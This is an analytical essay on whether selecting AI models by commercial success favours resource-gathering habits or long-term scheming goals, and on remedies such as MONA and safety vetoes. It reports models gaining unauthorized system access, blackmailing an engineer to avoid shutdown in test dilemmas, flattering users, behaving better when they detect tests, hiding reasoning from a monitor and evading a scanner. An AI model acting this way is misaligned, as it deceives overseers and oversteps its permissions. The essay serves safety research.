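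Some recent incidents look more like local drives than long-term plans. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. The models were being tested without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Access to a computer is a resource, and by this account the models acquired it for the task at hand. Anthropic was still investigating when it gave this explanation, and nothing connects the behaviour to commercial selection.

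### One general motive or many habits

Mallen's main argument against patchworks is that they do badly in unfamiliar situations. If a model has no suitable habit for a training task but can work out what would earn a high score, training strengthens whatever led it to work that out. A general motive is useful in many tasks, so training strengthens it more often than it strengthens any single habit. Mallen compares this with the way language models learn general rules from text instead of memorizing each passage. A general motive may also use fewer of the network's parameters than hundreds of separate habits.

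A chatbot sold to many industries would face this kind of variety. Suggesting that the customer connect an order database to the chatbot is useful to a shop but not to a law firm. A model that aimed to make itself hard to replace could find something to connect at either business.

Mallen also accepts the counter-argument that training may involve only a few kinds of incentive. If a developer always uses the same reward model and the same kinds of test, one drive for each incentive may be enough. A firm that compares its chatbots by renewals, ratings and running costs uses three measures, however varied its clients are. Habits of asking for access, agreeing with people and keeping answers short might do well on all three. Habits are also faster, since the model doesn't have to reason about how the firm will choose its next release.

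General motives also require more knowledge. To seek renewals, a chatbot must understand that the firm compares them and predict what will affect them months later. Mallen expects errors in this understanding or prediction to most disadvantage motives whose aims are far removed from the action, such as long-run profit. This favours habits in weaker models, but the advantage should shrink as models get better at planning and understanding their circumstances.

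Another reason to expect scheming is that a vast range of long-term goals would each give a model a reason to seek selection. One commenter on Mallen's essay objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Mallen treats such tendencies as a Bayesian prior, which selection then updates. He does not expect the most strongly favoured motive to win automatically, because developers will not optimize behaviour hard enough for that.

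Whether selection produces a habit or a goal depends partly on the number of rounds. Suppose a habit begins with 100 times the influence of a general motive, and the motive's influence relative to the habit grows by 5 per cent each round. The two would have equal influence after about 94 rounds, since 1.05⁹⁴ ≈ 100. That would take nearly 24 years of quarterly releases but only about 20 days of five-hour training cycles. On these assumptions, slow commercial selection could strengthen an existing habit long before it replaced that habit with a goal. If a commercial model has a general motive, the motive more likely came from faster training or pretraining.

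### What developers' own testing favours

Developers also select models by testing them before release. They run evaluations not used in training, read transcripts and sometimes examine a model's internal activity. This creates another path in the causal graph, where the model's behaviour in tests affects the developer's trust, which affects whether the model is released. Misaligned motives then face conflicting pressures, because behaviour that earns a high reward in training may look bad to an inspector.

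The honest test, in which a developer truthfully offers a model a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour, is meant to expose some of these motives. In one version, the developer gives the model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should take the reward, even if it knows the developer will then refuse to release it. A deployment influence-seeker should decline, because revealing itself would lose it the influence it wants. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research warns that training against bad results may merely teach reward-seekers to distrust such offers.

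Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models, of which 800 have only harmless habits, 150 are reward-seekers and 50 are deployment influence-seekers. The tests reject 5 per cent of the harmless models, 90 per cent of the reward-seekers and 10 per cent of the influence-seekers, leaving 760 harmless models, 15 reward-seekers and 45 influence-seekers. Testing has cut the share of misaligned models from 20 to about 7 per cent, but it has also raised the proportion of those misaligned models that are influence-seekers from a quarter to three quarters.

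Redwood Research expects competition to make this worse. A developer that keeps finding misalignment can release the model anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Training against the signs may remove the misaligned motive, but it may also make the model better at passing inspection. Schemers have the same advantage as influence-seekers, because they also need to be deployed.

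In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment fell to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a steering vector from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This result does not show whether the model behaved well because it wanted to be released or because it had learned a habit of behaving especially well in situations that resembled tests. *From Personas to Intentions: Towards a Science of Motivations* calls for new tools to separate such explanations.

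Commercial selection and safety testing may therefore favour different things. If an inspector notices that a chatbot asks for unnecessary permissions, the firm can train the habit away, and a simple habit includes no strategy for hiding. A deployment influence-seeker, however, has reason to please both customers and inspectors. Good testing should make troublesome habits rarer, but any unwanted long-horizon behaviour that survives it is then somewhat more likely to come from a goal.

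### After release

Even so, fitness-seekers are less alarming than schemers in several ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that people could often satisfy them easily, for example by granting a high reward. Separate copies of a reward-seeker also have no shared goal, because each cares about its own episode. Many fitness-seekers would not care about events years away, because their success in training always depended on more immediate consequences, so they would have little reason to sabotage the safety of future models.

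This last reassurance weakens if a developer selects on distant outcomes. If a firm compares chatbots by renewals after 90 days, a model that aimed to be selected would need goals that extend 90 days ahead, though not a decade ahead.

Training on live use could also lengthen a model's horizon. Redwood Research considers a developer that rewards each action for its estimated contribution to a whole deployment's success. A reward-seeker might then treat the entire deployment as a single episode, which would give its actions a common aim and much more time to pursue it. Cursor's training on live use covers a much shorter period, because it usually rewards Composer for reactions that arrive within an hour.

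A deployment influence-seeker's time horizon might lengthen without any further training. Once it is deployed and performing well, it may have little more influence to gain in the near term. Redwood Research suggests that even a slight concern for later influence could then start to affect its decisions.

Reflection is a more general problem for the theory. Mallen acknowledges that his causal graph leaves out what happens when a model reasons about its own motives, and that this might matter more than anything in the graph. For instance, a reward-seeker that learns it is no longer in training has to work out what seeking reward now means. It might act as if training could still be going on, fall back on its other drives or adopt a new aim. Reflection may favour long-term goals, because a model that cares about the distant future has much more reason to preserve its goal than one that cares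 only about its current reward.

A new aim could also spread between copies of a model through memory files, shared code or further training. Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on X, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler". An aim that spread this way might appear only once and still affect many copies.

The seriousness of this objection depends on the product. A support chatbot that begins each ten-minute conversation afresh has little opportunity to revise its motives or pass them on, while a team of agents that works for weeks with a shared memory has far more. Continuous training would limit the drift somewhat, because every copy would still have to earn high rewards, but a model could do that and still keep a long-term aim, acting on it only when this would not lower its reward. Selection for successful behaviour is therefore a better guide to the motives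 of the chatbot than to those of the agents.

### Pretraining and the order of training

Another objection is that a model's motives come mostly from pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their pretraining text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model might ask for permissions because a diligent human assistant would, rather than because selection on renewals created the habit.

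Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide some evidence that pretraining matters. They studied fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not named Claude. The researchers concluded that the model was continuing a dramatic story as its pretraining text suggested, because its safety training had included almost no examples of agents using tools. They then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behaved well. With enough of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

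However, pretraining and commercial selection can both matter. Pretraining supplies the characters, and a developer who compares checkpoints may prefer one that expresses a particular character more strongly. If two candidates already differ in this way, choosing between them provides at most one bit of information but could change behaviour in many situations. OpenAI's choice of the HH update may have been an example, since its tone differed noticeably in a range of conversations. Mallen also expects imitation to have less influence as developers do more reinforcement learning.

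Later training can also distort a character. The LessWrong page for *the persona selection model* describes how this might happen with resources. At first, an assistant gathers information and resources because it has reasoned that they will help it serve people. Repeating that reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, leaving an assistant that gathers resources for their own sake. Commercial selection would not prevent this, because the assistant's behaviour towards customers might hardly change.

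The same kind of fading could make a schemer less dangerous. If it never gets a chance during training to act on its long-term goal, the reasoning that connects the goal to its behaviour may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Comparing how strongly selection favours each motive therefore gives only a rough idea of which motives a model will have after training.

The order of training adds to this uncertainty. Mallen describes a model that tries a reward hack early on, gets caught several times and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would later have succeeded. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. A lineage selected on renewals could likewise end up with different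 motives depending on what its first successful checkpoint had already learned, even if every later selection followed the same rule.

### How far trained behaviour generalizes

The dispute over whether selection produces habits or goals depends partly on whether training in one setting changes behaviour in others. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by generating dilemmas that resembled their evaluation and fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's replies also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other situations.

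A dataset of only 3 million tokens matched the improvement that the researchers had obtained from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and it gave the best overall result in the broader audit. It contained conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so the assistant never had to choose whether to misbehave. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the replies.

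Filtering transcripts by commercial success resembles the less effective method, since the firm collects examples of behaviour without trying to teach the reasons behind it. By analogy, a chatbot trained on conversations that led to renewals might learn to suggest connecting order databases without becoming more likely to gather resources elsewhere. The habit could generalize further if the chatbot in those conversations also explained to clients why an assistant should have as much access as possible. However, Kutasov and colleagues were deliberately teaching ethical behaviour, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on resource-gathering.

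Later experience at Anthropic also suggests that broad changes are hard to achieve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If developers often fail to instil a general disposition on purpose, a firm that selects on renewals seems less likely to instil one by accident. But safety training has the same difficulty and may not reach the situations where a commercially useful habit appears. Even a narrow habit can gather a lot of resources if the situation that triggers it occurs in millions of conversations.

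## Measuring the effect and weakening it

A developer could test the thesis by building many lineages from one starting model, selecting some by revenue and others at random, and checking whether the two groups treat future resources differently. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on language models. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proposes the closest one, which would train an open-weight model on tasks that pair a goal with a rule of conduct. Human feedback would reward following the rule in one phase, and an automatic scorer would reward only finishing the task in another. This would measure how quickly rule-following declines, but not whether models accumulate resources.

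### A test on lineages

The test needs matched choices between finishing the present task well and gaining something useful later. For example, the support chatbot might have room in a message for either a full answer or a shorter one plus a request for database access. Testers vary how much worse the shorter answer is and find the loss of quality at which the model makes the request half of the time. That loss measures how much answer quality the model will give up for access.

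Two sets of control choices help interpret the results. In the first, access is worthless because the client's contract ends that day. A model that requests it just as often is probably acting from habit, which would support the thesis as much as planning would. The second set offers later benefits that are not resources, such as a note that will save the customer time tomorrow. If the amount the model will give up rises equally for these benefits, selection has favoured foresight in general.

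In each generation, the developer trains candidates with the same data, rewards and episode length. In one group of lineages it keeps the candidate that earns the most, and in the other it keeps one at random. It never uses the matched choices for training or selection. The test would be easier in a simulated market, where the developer could set when access starts to pay off. If that happens after 60 days, selection on 30 days of revenue should not raise the price, but selection on 90 days should. Moving customers between candidates during the test, as in context swapping, should remove most of the effect.

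Chance makes a single lineage nearly useless as evidence. With the earlier figures for 20 candidates and an exact metric, selection moves the trait by 0.19 standard deviations per generation, while accidents move it by about 0.5 in a random direction. After ten generations, selection has contributed 1.9 standard deviations and chance typically 1.6. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about

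2 × (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.19)² / 10 ≈ 11

lineages in each group. That means roughly 2,300 training runs, since the random group needs only one candidate per generation. With the noisier metric, based on 200 clients per candidate, it would need about 100 lineages in each group. The experiment is therefore practical only with small models or cheap fine-tuning.

The thesis would gain support if resource-favouring behaviour increased more under revenue selection than under random selection, and if the gap widened over the generations and appeared only when the selection window was long enough to include the payoff. An equal increase in both groups would point to ordinary training as the cause. An equal increase under short and long windows would suggest that requests for access help with something immediate. A large enough experiment that found no gap, or found that revenue selection reduced the behaviour,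 would count against the thesis, at least for that market.

Testing one finished model cannot settle the question, because a high price might come from pretraining text about diligent assistants and there would be no earlier value to compare it with. Running the matched choices on a company's archived checkpoints would show a trend but not its cause, because successive releases also differ in data, size and training methods.

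The price can also miss rare behaviour, as a result from Brennan and colleagues illustrates. They analyse a learner that estimates how often its environment rewards breaking a rule. After h experiences in which only following the rule paid, and n in which only breaking it paid, the learner breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

The learner's chance of violating the rule on a given choice reaches one half after h experiences, but the first violation typically comes after only about √(2h ln 2). If h is 100, a violation is more likely than not within the first 12 experiences, even though the learner still follows the rule 89 per cent of the time at that point. Testers should therefore record how often a model makes each choice, including the rare ones.

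The same paper gives another example of selection favouring behaviour that individual rewards do not. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. All copies in a generation face the same outcome, so a lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent choose good conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always finished the task. This example involves shared risk rather than delayed benefits, so it does not directly support the thesis.

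### Changing what selection measures

The simplest remedy is to shorten the selection window. In the earlier comparison of two chatbots, totalling revenue over only one or two periods kept version A instead of the accumulating version B. A short window also speeds up testing, but it hides delayed harm, such as later cancellations.

A short window fails if the resources are already in place when it opens. B earns more than A in the second period alone, so each comparison has to start with new accounts. A short window also fails if the firm selects chatbots by early signs of later revenue. Suppose a firm learns that clients who connect a database in their first week tend to renew, and then selects chatbots by first-week connections. Its window is seven days, but it is still selecting for renewals.

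Another approach is to charge each candidate for the resources it uses or accumulates. The charge has to be higher for longer windows. For example, if the firm deducted 1 unit per period for every account under version B, A would win over four periods, but B would still win over twelve. The best evidence that charges work comes from Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where a price on tokens made agents write less but also ruined their arithmetic. Nobody seems to have tested a charge for permissions or stored data, which are harder to set a charge for because many are useful to the customer. A model under such a charge could also shift to resources the developer forgot to include.

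The developer could also choose fine-tuning data without outcome labels, either by sampling transcripts at random or by having reviewers judge them without knowing which clients renewed. Renewals would then no longer affect which transcripts are selected, but the model would probably improve more slowly. In the planning experiments of Corrêa and colleagues, removing the success filter lost about three quarters of the gain, although that filter used labels of immediate success.

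Random sampling does not fully remove the influence of renewals, because clients who leave stop producing transcripts. If versions A and B start with equal numbers of accounts, B will have 1.91 times as many left after twelve periods, and about 66 per cent of a random sample of new transcripts would come from B. The firm can correct for this by taking equal numbers of transcripts from each version, but it also needs to correct within each version, where a habit that keeps clients will be over-represented too.

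### Reference data when preferences change

Mixing in reference data limits how far repeated selection can move a model, as Ferbach and colleagues proved for users with fixed preferences. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences change as well. Users' picks make up a share η of each training set, and after each round

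new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's output

where β is how quickly users come to like what they see. If η is 1, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage can take over completely, and the users' preferences settle on it. With enough reference data, the system instead has a single stable outcome, whatever its starting point.

The researchers tested this using simulated users and an image generator with ten classes of picture. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds of training on their picks alone. When they preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes stayed close to even in both cases. But β was only 0.01 in these runs, so they show the effect of a strong initial preference better than the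 effect of changing preferences.

The condition for the mathematical guarantee is also much stricter than the experiments suggest is necessary. With choices as sharp as those in the experiments, Wei and colleagues' condition would limit users' picks to less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They describe the constants behind it as worst-case values, so a developer would have to find a workable mixture by trial.

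They also looked for a cheaper mixture that would keep four rare classes above 8 per cent each. When evenly balanced reference data made up half the set, all four classes fell short. Raising the reference share to 80 per cent worked, at a collection cost of 65,600 units. A set with only a third reference data, concentrated on the classes that needed protection, also worked and cost about 44,000 units. By analogy, a developer worried about requests for access might concentrate its reference data on conversations where a good assistant declines access it does not need.

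Customers' annoyance helps limit resource-gathering, so changes in their preferences could affect it. If customers grow used to chatbots that ask for broad permissions, fewer will leave over it, and selection will favour these requests more strongly.

Brennan and colleagues found further evidence, in small neural networks, that older data can protect good conduct. The networks first learned from human feedback when to follow a rule, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. In situations where people had never rewarded breaking the rule, a network that replayed its whole history broke it about 12 per cent of the time after 21 further experiences per situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest experience broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after an average of 3.5. But replay also preserves bad habits. When the task-only training came first,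 the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after a long period of human feedback.

Reference data do not protect against every kind of selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. It finds that adding real data does not guarantee improvement if the hired users' choices conflict with what genuine users want. Reference data would also fail to remove a habit they already contain, which is a risk if the developer uses old customer transcripts as its reference.

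### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

The remedies so far change the outer loop or the data that pass through it. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the method of Farquhar and colleagues, changes the inner loop. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness. An action that sets up a future payoff gains nothing from it unless the overseer can foresee why the action is useful. The researchers proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a poor action is wise.

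The main version of their loan experiment tested whether MONA prevents hidden reasoning, using the same model to rewrite each application and make the decision. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became better than was possible without using nationality, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

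A simpler experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Agents that optimized only one step ahead did not learn to cheat, while agents with long horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

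Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released results for neural-network agents in the same game. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a judge trained to predict good and bad outcomes. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails has had little opportunity to discover cheating, so the absence of cheating here is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe.

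Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems posed limited risks and MONA would lose good but surprising plans. They recommended better monitoring first, but expected monitoring to become less reliable. In their example, an agent trained to make a profit discovers ransomware. A scanner might catch its malicious code, but if the developer then used ordinary training to penalize detection, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. With MONA, the agent would have no reason to compress the code, because compression would not look useful to the overseer.

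None of this limits the outer loop. A firm could train 20 chatbots with MONA, keep the one with the most renewals, and repeat the process every quarter. If the chatbots differed in how often they asked for access, selecting for renewals could still favour those that asked most.

### A judge tuned on revenue

Commercial results can also return through the judge that gives approval. Suppose a full answer earns the chatbot an immediate reward of 1.00, and a shorter answer with a request for database access earns 0.95. A judge that sees no special value in access approves of both equally, so training favours the full answer. The firm then tunes the judge to predict renewals, and the judge learns that a request raises the chance of renewal from 75 to 85 per cent. If a renewal counts for 1 unit, the totals become:

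| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Shorter answer and request | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.80 |

Training now favours the request because the judge applies a 90-day horizon. Each update still depends only on the current conversation, and the discount factor is still 0.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help with a plan the overseer could carry out personally. In the least safe, the overseer runs the task to its end in the real world and uses the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A judge trained on past renewals lies between these and resembles their example of an overseer who relies on a prediction market for the loan decisions. Traders might notice nationality hidden in the summaries and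 correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve of the trick without understanding it.

Revenue can influence the judge even if the judge never sees revenue data. If the firm tries five judges and keeps the one whose chatbots sell best, it has selected the judge by revenue. To prevent this, the firm would have to keep sales results from the people who train and choose the judge, but then the judge could not learn from customers which advice turned out to be useful.

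### Safety tests that can veto a release

A developer can also set aside safety tests, never train on them, and reject any candidate that fails, however much it earns. Unlike adding safety to the overall score, this veto gives a candidate no benefit for exceeding the pass mark and does not let high revenue make up for a failure. The matched choices could serve as one such test, with a limit on how much a model may give up for access, provided that the developer keeps a separate set of choices for measuring the trend.

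OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts and without a test for sycophancy, which shows why the veto has to be binding and the tests specific. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's new memory feature had made the flattery worse. A test that starts every conversation fresh could miss an effect that builds up through memory.

Vetoes take time and sometimes reject good models. They also weaken with repeated use. If a test has a 90 per cent chance of catching each faulty candidate, and the developer submits ten faulty candidates whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

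Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what repeated testing does to a whole population. The simulated models carry abstract beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its score is positive but its value is negative. Models with higher scores leave more copies. If scores and values follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

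1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

When test scores were uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), the share of deceptive beliefs began at 25 per cent and rose to 34.7 per cent by the end of the simulation, because selection removed low-scoring beliefs whether they were good or bad. When the test measured value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Only 10 per cent came from the deceptive cluster, but deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 per cent of the final population. Comparing these figures overstates the growth, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have positive scores and negative values, and so count as deceptive.

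Improving the evaluator over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the population's true value when done alone. Combining both measures with random mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. In the simulation, higher scores always bring more copies, which is closer to choosing models by benchmark than to vetoing them. A pass mark would weaken this selection pressure, but deceptive traits that met it would still survive.

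The remedies act at different points, so a developer could combine several of them:

| Remedy | What it limits | Evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter selection window | Credit for late effects | Arithmetic and toy environments | Misses delayed harm | Early signs stand in for later revenue |
| Charges for resources | Profit from accumulation | A simulated market that charged for tokens | Less careful or less useful work | The model gathers something with no price |
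| Data without outcome labels | The influence of later success on fine-tuning | Indirect, from planning puzzles | Slower improvement | Clients who stay supply more transcripts |
| Reference data | Growth over repeated rounds | Proofs, image and text generators, small networks | Collecting data and slower adaptation | The data contain the habit |
| MONA | Long plans learned in training | Three small environments | Loses good but surprising plans | Revenue shapes the judge or the choice of checkpoint |
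| Safety veto | Release of models with known faults | The GPT-4o case and an abstract simulation | Delays and rejected models | Repeated attempts, or faults nobody tests for |

### Curing flattery without lengthening the horizon

The best-known remedy for flattery, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, conflicts with most of these ways of weakening the selection effect. OpenAI's promise to do this is sensible, because someone who enjoys praise for a bad business plan today may regret it a month later. But measuring satisfaction a month later also rewards everything else that keeps people using the product.

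Suppose a developer compares three versions of an assistant, with these invented results:

| Version | Good ratings on the day | Users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 60% |
| Flattering | 80% | 55% |
| Hard to leave | 70% | 70% |

The plain version is not selected under either measure, because the flattering version gets the highest ratings on the day and the version that users find hard to leave has the most activity over 30 days.

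A longer window may not remove the flattery. Daily return visits favoured the flattering HH version of GPT-4o, although a test lasting months might have favoured a less flattering one.

MONA does not resolve the conflict, because a model can flatter someone in a single step. Liang and others propose reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of advice before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes the reward depend on outcomes, which let hacking return in their loan experiment when a frozen model made the decisions. They would rather improve people's ability to judge each answer directly. This keeps the horizon short but requires raters to recognize bad advice before its effects appear.

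A developer could also measure long-term satisfaction separately from continued use. A month after a conversation, it could ask a random sample of users, including those who had left, whether the advice had turned out well. It would reject versions that fell below a fixed standard and choose among the rest by the quality of individual answers. If users of the plain and hard-to-leave versions were equally satisfied, both would pass, and the hard-to-leave version would gain nothing from its higher retention. The flattering version would fail if enough of its users regretted following its advice.

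This would add a month to each release. It could also fail if people's preferences shift towards whatever the assistant does, as they do in Wei and colleagues' model. Someone who has come to depend on an assistant may sincerely report being satisfied with it. The developer could partly check for this by asking people who had never used that version to judge the same conversations and their outcomes.
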